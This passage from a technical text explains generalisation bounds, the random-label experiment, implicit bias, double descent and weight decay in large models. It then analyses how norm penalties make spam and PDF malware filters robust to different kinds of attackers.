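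Suppose every input has an ℓ2 norm of at most r, and the class contains all weight vectors with an ℓ2 norm of at most B. The best correlation is the maximum of (1/n) Σ σᵢ w·xᵢ. The best w points in the direction of the sum Σ σᵢxᵢ, so the maximum is B/n times the length of that sum. The random signs cancel much of it, and its average length is at most r√n. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most Br/√n. Inserting this into the general Rademacher bound, with a loss that falls from 1 to 0 as y·score rises from 0 to a chosen margin γ, gives

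R(h) ≤ (share of training examples with y·score below γ) + 2Br/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples, r = 1, γ = 1 and B = 5, the two added terms are 0.10 and 0.04. With B = 50 the first of them reaches 1 and the bound is useless. The number of features does not appear, so a detector with ten million features gets the same guarantee as one with ten if its weights are equally small relative to its margin. The designer has to fix B and γ in advance, or pay a little extra, through another union bound, to cover several values.

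Limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights gives a similar bound. If B now limits the sum of the absolute weights and no feature exceeds r in magnitude, the complexity is at most Br·√(2 ln(2d)/n), where d is the number of features. Each bound uses the dual of the weight norm to measure the inputs.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, cover a distribution Q over classifiers instead of a single one. Someone using Q draws a classifier at random for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

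average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the prior P. If P is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance τ² for each weight, and Q is the same Gaussian centred on the trained weights w, the divergence is ‖w‖₂²/(2τ²). This is the squared ℓ2 penalty that the Gaussian prior gave for the spam filter. For weights with norm 5, τ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the added term is about 0.04.

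The training error in this bound is that of the randomised classifier, whose weights carry noise of variance τ². If that noise ruins the fit, the bound is too loose to be useful. Reducing τ² preserves the fit but increases the divergence, and the increase grows with the number of weights. The bound is therefore tighter for solutions where many nearby settings of the weights fit equally well, because those weights don't need to be precise.

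### The random-label experiment

Large image classifiers usually have more weights than training examples, so researchers in the 2010s wanted to know which measures of complexity, if any, explained their low test error. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks on the result, using the same architecture, optimiser and settings as with the true labels.

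The networks learnt the random labels. A small Inception network with 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. The networks also fitted images of random noise, and did so sooner than they fitted real photographs with random labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.2% of the random labels with no settings adjusted for the task.

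They then trained on the true labels with and without two common regularisers. Weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero at each step, which is equivalent to an ℓ2 penalty under plain gradient descent. Data augmentation here means training on random crops of each image. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Network | Crops and weight decay | Crops only | Weight decay only | Neither |
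|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| AlexNet | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 |

Weight decay changed test accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points, and cropping added 3 to 4 points. Changing the architecture had a far larger effect than either. All these networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, whichever regularisers were on.

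Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet. Test accuracy was 77.8% with augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training). It fell to 67.2% with weight decay alone and to 59.8% with none of them, which is still about 600 times the accuracy of guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation may help a network perform well on new data but is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

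### Which explanations the experiment refutes

The experiment refutes explanations of generalisation that assign one complexity to the whole class of networks an architecture can represent. With random labels, the Inception network had a training error of 0 and a test error of about 0.9, so any bound that holds for every network in the class and any labels must allow a gap of about 0.9 between the two errors. The same bound applies to the true labels, because the architecture, images and sample size are unchanged, so it can't explain why the gap was then only 0.11 to 0.14.

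Bounds based on Rademacher complexity or the VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way) fail in this way when the class is everything the architecture can represent. Zhang and colleagues also ruled out uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much a trained network changes when one training example changes, because it too ignores the labels.

The networks reached the memorising solutions with ordinary training. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, this means that training is not confined to a small and simple part of the class. If it were, the networks could not have fitted random labels, and the high test error would have come with a high training error.

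Random-label experiments do not rule out bounds that depend on which classifier training finds. In the Occam bound, ln 1/P(h) can be small for the network that fits the true labels and large for the one that fits random labels. It must be large for nearly all random labellings, because no prior can give a high probability to more than a few classifiers. Fitting 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 3.3 bits per label, which makes the term that the bound adds to the training error larger than 1.

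For true labels the term can be much smaller. Wilson cites a guarantee by Lotfi and colleagues (2022) that, with 95% confidence, a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Under the simple formula above, a guarantee that good would need a description of at most about 4,000 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per training image. Networks trained on real images with their true labels evidently have much shorter descriptions than their number of weights suggests.

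The random-label result does not exclude generalisation bounds based on the norm and margin of the trained network. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, however, Sterkenburg and colleagues report that such bounds typically exceed 1, which makes them uninformative because an error rate cannot be higher than 1. Using a linear method on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the fitted weights from about 220 to 390. This does not contradict the norm-based bound, because the two results use different features, but it shows that a smaller norm need not mean a better classifier when the representation changes.

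The classical mathematics also remains valid. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of data requires a simple class of classifiers. A complex class may still do well on the distributions that occur in practice, but explaining why requires a different argument.

### What gradient descent prefers

If many classifiers fit the training data perfectly and no penalty separates them, the training procedure determines which one is learned. This is called implicit regularisation, or implicit bias. It is simple to derive for linear regression with more features than examples. Gradient descent changes the weights by adding multiples of the training inputs, so if it starts from zero, its solution is always a linear combination of those inputs. The only such combination that fits every label is the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

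When a linear score can separate the classes, as with the one-word spam filter, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, as the weights grow without limit, their direction converges to that of the hard-margin support vector machine, the separator that keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) adds that this holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

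A spam filter with only two words and no penalty shows how this works. One word occurs in 30 spam messages and the other in three different spam messages. Each weight grows independently and satisfies e^w + w = nt + 1, where n is the word's count and t is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by a small step size). At t = 1 the weights are 3.32 and 1.07, a ratio of about 3. At t = 1,000 they are 10.3 and 8.0, and at t = 1,000,000 they are 17.2 and 14.9. The ratio tends to 1 because the support vector machine solution depends only on the nearest examples, not on how many there are.

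With a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the same counts gave weights of 2.43 and 0.88. Stopping early therefore has roughly the same effect as the penalty, while training for a very long time discards the evidence in the counts. In the limit of long training, the weights point in the same direction as they do under an ℓ2 penalty as λ shrinks to zero. That direction is a poor choice for this filter, since a word's appearance in three messages may well be a coincidence.

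The large-margin result matters for overparametrised classifiers because a linear score can almost always separate the training classes when there are far more features than examples. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this result to apply an error bound for the maximum-margin classifier to logistic regression trained by gradient descent. Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine-learning research should develop ideas, the margin in their experiments on image data kept growing after training error reached zero.

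It remains unclear how much of deep learning's success depends on this bias. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers sampled weights at random until they found a network with a low training loss. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. He concludes that solutions that do well on new data occupy much more of the space of weights than solutions that overfit, so the optimiser's bias can help but is not essential.

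### Double descent

In the classical account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains capacity and moves from underfitting to overfitting. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that, for several kinds of model, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows further. Wilson notes that physicists had described the effect about thirty years earlier.

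Linear regression shows what causes the peak. With 100 examples, independent Gaussian features and the smallest-norm solution whenever several fit perfectly, label noise adds an expected test error of d/(99 − d) times the noise variance for d features below the threshold, and 100/(d − 101) times above it. This multiple is about 1 with 50 features, 10 with 90, 11 with 110, 1 again with 200, and 0.1 with 1,000. Near 100 features, some combinations of features hardly vary in the training data, so fitting the noise requires very large weights on them. With many more features, much smaller weights are enough. However, when the signal is spread evenly over all the features, the smallest-norm solution recovers a smaller share of the true weights as features are added.

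An ℓ2 penalty of strength λ directly limits the enormous weights. In a direction where the training inputs have a total size s, ordinary least squares multiplies the noise by 1/s. The penalty changes this factor to s/(s² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ). Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that for certain linear regression models, whose inputs vary equally in all directions, the best ℓ2 penalty removes the peak in test error, so test performance never gets worse as the number of examples or the size of the model grows. In their experiments, a well-tuned penalty also reduced double descent in neural networks.

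A peak in test error may therefore mean that λ is too small, or that the designer used the same λ for every model size, rather than that the model has too many parameters. The number of parameters may also be the wrong measure of model complexity. Curth and colleagues (2023), whom Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, argued that for several of Belkin's non-neural examples, the second descent disappears and the curve returns to the classical U-shape when researchers count effective parameters instead. Their argument does not cover deep networks.

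### Fitting noise without much harm

Some models fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting or benign interpolation. For these models, there is a limit to how small any bound on the generalisation gap can be. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels. A classifier with zero training error therefore has a gap of at least 0.10, however many examples it trains on.

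For linear regression, Peter Bartlett and colleagues split the fitted function into a simple part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that fits the noise. The spikes do little harm if they affect very few new inputs. Suppose a spam filter treats positive scores as spam, and each message contains a code that occurs in no other message. One spam message has been wrongly labelled as legitimate, and its ordinary words give it a score of 3. A weight of −4 on its code lowers the score to −1, which fits the wrong label. No new message contains the code, so the weight does not affect the filter's error on ordinary mail. Fitting the wrong label by lowering the weight on "lottery" instead would cause mistakes on new mail.

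Whether overfitting is benign depends on the data and on which directions the model uses to fit the noise. A model with many rarely used directions can fit the noise there, but one near the interpolation threshold has too few of these directions and has to distort the weights it uses for everything else.

### Simplicity as an explanation

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. He attributes the limit on overfitting to a "soft inductive bias", which means that the model can represent almost anything but tends towards simple solutions among those that fit.

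Wilson's main example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that doubles with each power of x. It uses low powers where it can, so it fits smooth functions well, but it can also fit pure noise. Wilson also compared a second-order polynomial with two of order 15, one unpenalised and one whose penalty increased with the power. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two on each of three problems and at every sample size from 10 to 100. The usual ℓ2 penalty treats all powers alike, and Wilson blames it for a textbook result that Bayesian model comparison favours polynomials of intermediate order. On this account, the shape of the prior matters more than the number of weights.

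The preference is less explicit in neural networks. Wilson cites evidence that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do, which would tighten the Occam bound as networks grow. He says the reason is an open question.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that nobody has justified the appeal to "simplicity". The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of classifiers, which has a definite mathematical meaning, but the simplicity of an individual classifier depends on the language used to describe it. They acknowledge that the PAC-Bayes bounds Wilson relies on apply to individual models and give informative numbers. But those bounds are tight only if the classifiers that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem that can fail. They cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that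 the bias of common networks towards simple functions suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

The two sides disagree more about what counts as an explanation than about the mathematics. The Occam bound is valid for any prior fixed in advance, and Lotfi's 16.6% is a real guarantee, but it doesn't explain why a short program can predict the labels of photographs. Wilson replies that translating between two programming languages adds at most some kilobytes to a description, which is negligible next to terabytes of training data. That seems right for large language models, but not for most detectors. With 10,000 examples, one extra kilobyte of description brings the bound's added term to about 0.53. The designer of a small detector therefore has to choose a prior that suits the problem.

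### What weight decay does in large models

Whether weight decay can be read as a Gaussian prior depends on the optimiser. At each step, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding (λ/2)‖w‖₂² to the loss. Most large language models use AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size but does not apply that division to the decay step. The decay is then no longer the gradient of a fixed penalty on the same scale as the loss, so λ does not correspond to a prior variance as simply as it did for the spam filter.

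D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, found that the penalised objective does not explain the benefit of weight decay, even under ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They trained image classifiers with the same weight decay but different learning rates. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same value of the MAP objective, but their test errors differed. Test error was lowest with large learning rates early in training.

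Their explanation is that weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss from falling to zero. The random choice of examples at each step then continues to disturb the weights, which favours networks whose outputs are less sensitive to weight changes. The researchers present this mechanism as a conjecture, supported by experiments but not proved. Test error depended mainly on the product ηλ, with the best value near 0.005 on one image dataset.

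Language models are often trained on each piece of text only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise it. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters in this way and found almost no generalisation gap, even without weight decay. Weight decay still lowered the final training loss, but they achieved the same reduction without it by adjusting the learning rate to match, so long as they used full numerical precision. In the lower precision that large training runs normally use, some runs without weight decay diverged. They write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but soften "never" to "seldom" in their conclusion.

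*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) discusses a related interpretation, in which AdamW's weights are approximately a moving average of past updates and weight decay determines how quickly old updates fade. With a learning rate η of 0.0006 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, the average covers roughly 1/(ηλ), or about 17,000 steps. The approximation ignores that later updates depend on earlier ones.

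Recent experiments agree fairly well that weight decay matters more when a model is trained repeatedly on the same data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared conventional language models with diffusion models, which generate text by gradually filling in or refining a whole passage. Weight decay helped neither kind when they were trained once on 96 billion tokens (word fragments), but it improved the final results when they were trained 96 times on one billion tokens, even for the diffusion models, which already tolerated repetition well. *AlphaDecay* (2025), however, reports consistent benefits in pretraining for models with 60 million to a billion parameters. Its decay values were 0.00001 or less, against the usual 0.1, so the two results may not be comparable.

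With repeated data, the best weight decay can be far above the usual default. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found an optimum of 3.2 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for a 300-million-parameter one. Without this tuning, the larger model could wrongly appear worse, much as in the linear models with double descent. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fitted a formula for the loss caused by repetition and found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the formula's overfitting coefficient by about 70%. When the model saw each example only once, the stronger decay increased the loss at every compute budget.

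The best amount of weight decay also depends on whether the model will be fine-tuned. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss after pretraining, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Stronger decay also made classes easier to separate with a linear score on the model's internal representations and reduced overfitting to the pretraining data.

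Most detectors train on far less data than language models and repeat it many times, so the results for repeated data are probably the better guide. Those results support tuning weight decay for each detector, but they don't support treating the chosen value as a measured belief about the weights.

### New inputs from the same source

All these bounds assume, as cross-validation does, that new inputs come independently from the training distribution. The first step of the Occam bound, Hoeffding's inequality, already requires this. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a substantial assumption, though one that the debate over deep learning does not question. The union bound only accounts for the classifier's dependence on the training data, so it gives no protection when new inputs depend on the classifier.

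An attacker supplies exactly such inputs. If 1% of inputs are bad and attackers learn to disguise them all, the detection rate falls to zero, but the overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point. Even a tight guarantee on average error would therefore have said very little about detection under attack. (Training on attacked inputs is one response, but it brings an overfitting problem of its own.)

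An attacker can also exploit memorised noise that is harmless on ordinary data. In the spam filter above, the code with a weight of −4 never appears in new mail, so no test set would reveal it. A spammer who discovers the code can paste it into a message that scores 3, and the filter will let the message through.

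## Spam and PDF malware filters: which penalty resists which attacker

A spam filter that hasn't overfit can still be easy to evade if most of its score comes from one or two words. Spam researchers noticed this in the 2000s and proposed spreading the weight over more words. Later theory showed that whether this helps depends on which changes to a message are easy for the attacker to make.

### How spam research came to the problem

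In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who knows the classifier perfectly. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (2009), describe it as a one-shot game. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and showed that an attacker can learn enough from a linear filter's decisions alone to attack it.

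In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a spam filter to minimise its loss after the most damaging deletion of K features from each training message. They did this because a word such as "hurricane" may be a strong sign of spam in the training mail but absent a month later, and nobody can predict which words will disappear.

They compared it with an ordinary linear support vector machine on two collections of email, using only 50 training messages. On a public collection with 57 features, their method did better even with nothing deleted. On one author's mail, with 185 features, it did better for up to 20 deletions. With more deletions, neither method beat always guessing the more common class. They apparently deleted the test features at random, as in their tests on handwritten digits, so the results measure tolerance of missing words more than resistance to an attacker.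 They also chose K on held-out messages with the same number of deletions as the test messages, which the designer of a real filter could not do.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, worked on evening out the weights directly. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* that such proposals rested on heuristics, and nobody had clearly explained when evening out the weights would help.

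### Four features and two attackers

Suppose two filters each read four binary features, have a bias of −2, and flag any message that scores 0 or more. Filter A has weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and filter B has weights (1, 1, 1, 1), so both give a score of 2 to a spam message with all four features.

An attacker who deletes the first feature lowers A's score to −2, and the message gets through. With B, each deletion lowers the score by only 1, so the attacker must delete three features. Spreading the weights evenly helps against this attacker, who changes a few features a lot.

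Now suppose the features can take values between 0 and 1, and a different attacker can lower all of them by 0.5. A loses 4 × 0.5 = 2, and B loses 0.5 on each of four features, also 2. Both scores fall to 0, so spreading the weight doesn't help against this attacker.

The table adds a filter C, which splits the weight between two features, and an attacker whose change has a limited Euclidean length. Each entry is the most that the attacker can lower the score.

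| Filter | Total change of 1 (ℓ1) | Euclidean length of 1 (ℓ2) | Every feature by up to 0.5 (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C: (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| B: (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No choice of weights would improve the last column. To score 2 on this message with a bias of −2, the weights must add up to 4, so their absolute values add up to at least 4. Against the dense attacker, the designer can only avoid large positive and negative weights that cancel each other, because they would make the last column worse.

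### The worst change in a score

If an attacker adds a change δ to the input, a linear score changes by w·δ, whatever the input was. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value of w·δ over all changes of size one. An attacker limited to changes of size ε can therefore lower the score by at most ε‖w‖\*. This limit depends on how the size of a change is measured.

- If the absolute changes may add up to ε (an ℓ1 budget), then w·δ ≤ Σ|wⱼ||δⱼ| ≤ ‖w‖∞ · Σ|δⱼ| ≤ ε‖w‖∞. The attacker reaches this limit by spending everything on the feature with the largest absolute weight.
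- If each feature may change by up to ε (an ℓ∞ budget), the limit is ε‖w‖₁, and the attacker reaches it by moving every feature by ε.
- If the change may have a Euclidean length of up to ε (an ℓ2 budget), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ε‖w‖₂. The worst change is proportional to the weights.

The size of the smallest change that brings a flagged message down to the threshold is the message's score divided by the dual norm of the weights. For an ℓ1 budget, this is 2/4 = 0.5 with filter A and 2/1 = 2 with filter B. Doubling all the weights and the bias would double both the score and the norm, leaving evasion as hard as before. A penalty that shrinks them all in proportion therefore doesn't make evasion harder. To do that, it has to reduce the norm by a larger factor than it reduces the scores of bad inputs.

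Real features limit the attacker further because a word can be deleted only once, so K deletions remove the K largest contributions to the score, not K times the largest. From a message containing every word, the attacker can remove at most the largest weight when K = 1, as with an ℓ1 budget, and the sum of all the positive weights when K equals the number of features. A spammer who can rewrite most of a message is therefore close to a dense attacker, and spreading the weights evenly offers little protection. In the example, four deletions lower the score by 4 under every filter in the table.

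### A penalty as a shared budget

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that training a support vector machine filter while an adversary changes its training examples can amount to adding a penalty.

Suppose the adversary can shift the m training examples in any way, provided the sizes of the shifts add up to at most c. The designer chooses w and b to minimise the total hinge loss after the worst such shifts. If no linear classifier separates the training data, this is the same problem as minimising

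c‖w‖\* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·scoreᵢ),

where ‖w‖\* is the dual of the norm that measures the shifts. The proof compares the two objectives for an arbitrary w and b.

1. Because the data are not separable, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary. Its hinge loss is already positive, so any further fall in y·score raises the loss by the same amount. Spending the whole budget on this example adds c‖w‖\*.
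2. No other way of spending the budget adds more. A shift of size s raises one example's loss by at most s‖w‖\*, and the sizes add up to at most c.

Suppose three examples have y·score equal to 3, 1 and −0.5, with ‖w‖\* = 2 and c = 1. Their losses are 0, 0 and 1.5. If the attacker uses the budget on the third example, its loss rises by c‖w‖\* = 2, to 3.5. Using it on the first would lower y·score from 3 to 1 and leave that example's loss at 0.

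The budget is c = 1/C, where C is the support vector machine's constant, so a small C corresponds to a large budget. In the standard machine, which squares the ℓ2 norm, 1/C is no longer the budget. Xu and colleagues note that squaring the norm is equivalent to using the plain norm with a different penalty strength.

The theorem shows that each norm penalty also corresponds to a type of adversary. The ℓ∞ penalty corresponds to an adversary with an ℓ1 budget, who concentrates changes on a few features. The ℓ1 penalty corresponds to one who changes every feature a little, and the ℓ2 penalty to one with a Euclidean budget. The prior on the weights and the expected attacker may favour different penalties. For example, a designer who thinks that most words carry almost no evidence has a reason to use the ℓ1 penalty, but if they expect spammers to change only a few words, they also have a reason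 to use the ℓ∞ penalty.

A designer can also hold a prior about the adversary, such as a probability distribution over the total disturbance. Minimising the expected worst-case loss then gives the same penalised problem, with c equal to the distribution's mean. If totals of 5 and 15 are equally likely, c is 10. Xu and colleagues, who considered this case, found it hard to imagine having a prior on a penalty coefficient, but a designer might know how noisy some data sources are.

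Feature scaling affects the implied budget too. Xu and colleagues interpret standardised features as an assumption that the noise is larger in some features than in others. This assumption may suit measurement noise but not spam. After standardisation, adding or deleting a word that occurs in half of all messages changes its feature by 2 units, while the change is about 32 units for a word that occurs in one message in a thousand. Changing the rare word therefore uses about 16 times as much of the budget, although a spammer can type either word with the same effort.

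### When the data are separable

The condition on the training data matters. Suppose there are only two messages, a spam message with x = 1 and a legitimate one with x = −1, and the score is wx. With c = 0.5, the penalised objective has its minimum of 0.5 at w = 1. The robust problem has a minimum of 0, which any weight of 2 or more achieves. At w = 2, for example, both messages have y·score = 2, and the adversary can lower one of these values to 1, where the loss is still 0.

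For separable data, the penalised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This restriction matters for text filters, because a filter with more words than training messages can usually separate them. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives a simpler result for separable data. The linear classifier that withstands the largest change to every training example is the maximum-margin classifier, which is also the one with the smallest dual norm among those with y·score of at least 1 on every example. Both messages in the example are equally far from the boundary at x = 0, and every positive w gives that boundary, so the two problems give different weights but flag the same messages.

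### A budget for every message

Spammers do not share a budget, since each can change their own message as much as its purpose allows. If every training example may shift by up to ε, the worst-case total loss is

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·scoreᵢ + ε‖w‖\*).

The norm is now inside the hinge loss. For the three examples above, with ε = 1, the losses become 0, 2 and 3.5. The first loss is 0 because that example's y·score of 3 can fall by 2 and still meet the margin of 1. A penalty outside the loss would increase the objective for large weights even when every example's y·score was high enough to withstand such a fall.

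Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative. To cover every case that a shared budget of c allows, separate budgets must let each example shift by c. The shifts across m training examples can then total mc, and the implied penalty can grow with m. They cite earlier work in which a norm-penalised classifier often did better under neutral noise than one trained with separate budgets. That objection seems weaker for spam, because every spammer has a reason to alter their message in the most damaging way.

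Globerson and Roweis had already used separate budgets. In their method, the hinge loss of example i is max(0, 1 − yᵢ·scoreᵢ + sᵢ), where sᵢ is the total of the K largest contributions to its correct classification. With one deletion, the spam message in the four-feature example has a loss of 1 − 2 + 4 = 3 under filter A and 0 under filter B. The method also keeps the usual squared ℓ2 penalty. It needs far more computation than an ordinary support vector machine because the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features.

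Dekel and colleagues gave each feature a value and let the adversary remove any set of features whose total value stays below a limit. Listing every such set is impractical, since 200 equally valuable features and ten deletions give about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets for each message. Dekel and colleagues instead found a linear program of manageable size that gives the exact answer when every value is 0 or 1, and an approximate one otherwise.

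Dekel and colleagues also replaced the squared ℓ2 penalty with a cap on the largest absolute weight. An ℓ2 penalty favours spreading the weight across features but does not enforce it. If one feature happens to equal the label in the training data, the filter will probably put most of its weight on that feature. They argue that sparse weights are worse still, because an attacker can then remove most of the evidence by deleting a few features. Their experiments suggested that their algorithms performed significantly better than Globerson and Roweis's approach.

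van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) object in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* that the worst case is much rarer in practice than random deletion, and that training for it is complex and slow. They minimise the average loss over all random corruptions instead. Suppose each feature vanishes with probability q and the surviving features are multiplied by 1/(1 − q), which keeps the average score unchanged. For squared loss, their formula then reduces to the ordinary loss plus

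q/(1 − q) · Σ wⱼ² · (mean of xⱼ² over the training examples).

Random deletion acts as a squared ℓ2 penalty that is larger for common features than for rare ones. At q = 0.5, it adds 16 for filter A on the four-feature message and only 4 for filter B, so it also favours even weights. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses which features to delete, but for a detector whose inputs mostly lose features by accident, the average case seems a more sensible target than the worst case.

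### What the theorem does not promise

Xu and colleagues' theorem covers shifts to the training examples, so to apply it to new mail we have to treat the new messages as shifted copies of the training messages with the same labels. If the shifts add up to at most c, the total hinge loss on the new messages is no larger than the penalised objective. Every misclassified message has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the number of mistakes is also no larger than the objective.

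Suppose a filter trained on 250 spam and 250 legitimate messages has a total hinge loss of 35 and a largest weight of 0.5, and c is 10. The objective is 35 + 10 × 0.5 = 40. If spammers change ten binary features in total across the spam messages, the filter makes at most 40 mistakes. But if they change one feature in each message, the total is 250 and the limit rises to 35 + 250 × 0.5 = 160, which would allow more than half the spam through. A penalty can therefore match the attacker's norm but account for far fewer changes than real attackers would make.

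The limit on total loss also applies to the collection as a whole, so it may leave one message easy to disguise, and a malware author needs only one file to get through.

The theorem's adversary differs from a real attacker in other ways too. It shifts examples of both classes, whereas spammers alter only spam. It can raise a feature as easily as lower it, because the proof requires a symmetric set of shifts, but some attackers can only add things. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the penalty matched to an attacker will give the best detection rate on new inputs, so that has to be tested.

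### Sparse weights against even weights

A practical drawback of an ℓ∞ penalty is that it rarely sets weights to zero. A sparse filter needs less memory and computation, which matters on phones and embedded devices, and its decisions are easier to interpret. Demontis and colleagues measured both the sparsity and the evenness of a filter's weights. Sparsity S is the share of weights that equal zero. Evenness E is ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞), where d is the number of features, so it is 1 when all the weights have the same absolute value and 1/d when only one is nonzero.

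The two measures conflict. At most (1 − S)d weights are nonzero, and none exceeds ‖w‖∞ in magnitude, so a filter with sparsity S can have an evenness E of at most 1 − S. All three filters reach this limit. Filter A has a sparsity of 0.75 and an evenness of 0.25, B has 0 and 1, and C has 0.5 for both.

To trade one property for the other, Demontis and colleagues proposed the octagonal penalty,

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1.

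For two features, the weight vectors with a penalty of 1 form an octagon with corners on the axes, where one weight is zero, and on the diagonals, where the weights are equal in size. Raising ρ lowers the penalty on equal weights relative to sparse ones. With ρ = 0.5, the penalty is 4 for filter A, 3 for C and 2.5 for B.

This penalty also corresponds to an adversary who can move every feature slightly and, at the same time, change a few features a lot, with ρ dividing the budget between the two changes. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, interpret the elastic net in regression the same way. It combines an ℓ1 and an ℓ2 penalty, whose coefficients limit two separate disturbances of the data.

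### The tests on spam and PDF files

Demontis and colleagues trained support vector machines with five penalties: ℓ1, squared ℓ2, ℓ∞, the elastic net and the octagonal penalty. They assumed a white-box attacker, who lowers the score of a bad input as far as possible within a limit on the number of changes.

The emails came from the TREC 2007 collection, which has about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails. The researchers used the 200 most informative words from the first 5,000 emails as binary features, and the simulated attacker could add or remove a few of these words. The PDF collection had about 5,500 harmless and 6,000 malicious files, with 114 features that count keywords for actions inside a file. Removing a keyword can break the file, so this attacker could only increase counts, up to the highest value seen in training. Both attacks are sparse, meaning that they change only a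 few features.

For each collection, they drew 500 good and 500 bad samples at random, trained on half of them and attacked the bad samples in the other half. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) up to a false positive rate of 10% and plotted it against the number of features the attacker could change.

Detectors trained with the ℓ∞ penalty lost performance most slowly in both spam and PDF malware filtering, as the theory predicts for a sparse attacker. The octagonal penalty was somewhat less secure but produced much sparser weights. Demontis and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ machines can "drastically outperform" the security of standard ones under sparse attacks, and they warn that many security systems use the standard machine without much thought about attackers.

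The researchers chose C, and the mixing parameters of the elastic net and octagonal penalties, by cross-validation on AUC + αE + βS, so they did not tune for detection alone. For spam, they set α to 0.2 and β to 0.1. Filter B then gets 0.2 from the last two terms and filter A gets 0.125, so the procedure would choose B even if its AUC were up to 0.075 lower. For PDF files, both constants were 0.1, and all three filters in the example would get the same amount from those terms. The researchers used the same rule for all five penalties, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But it does not show how an ℓ∞ filter would compare with a standard one if someone tuned both purely for accuracy, or purely for detection under attack.

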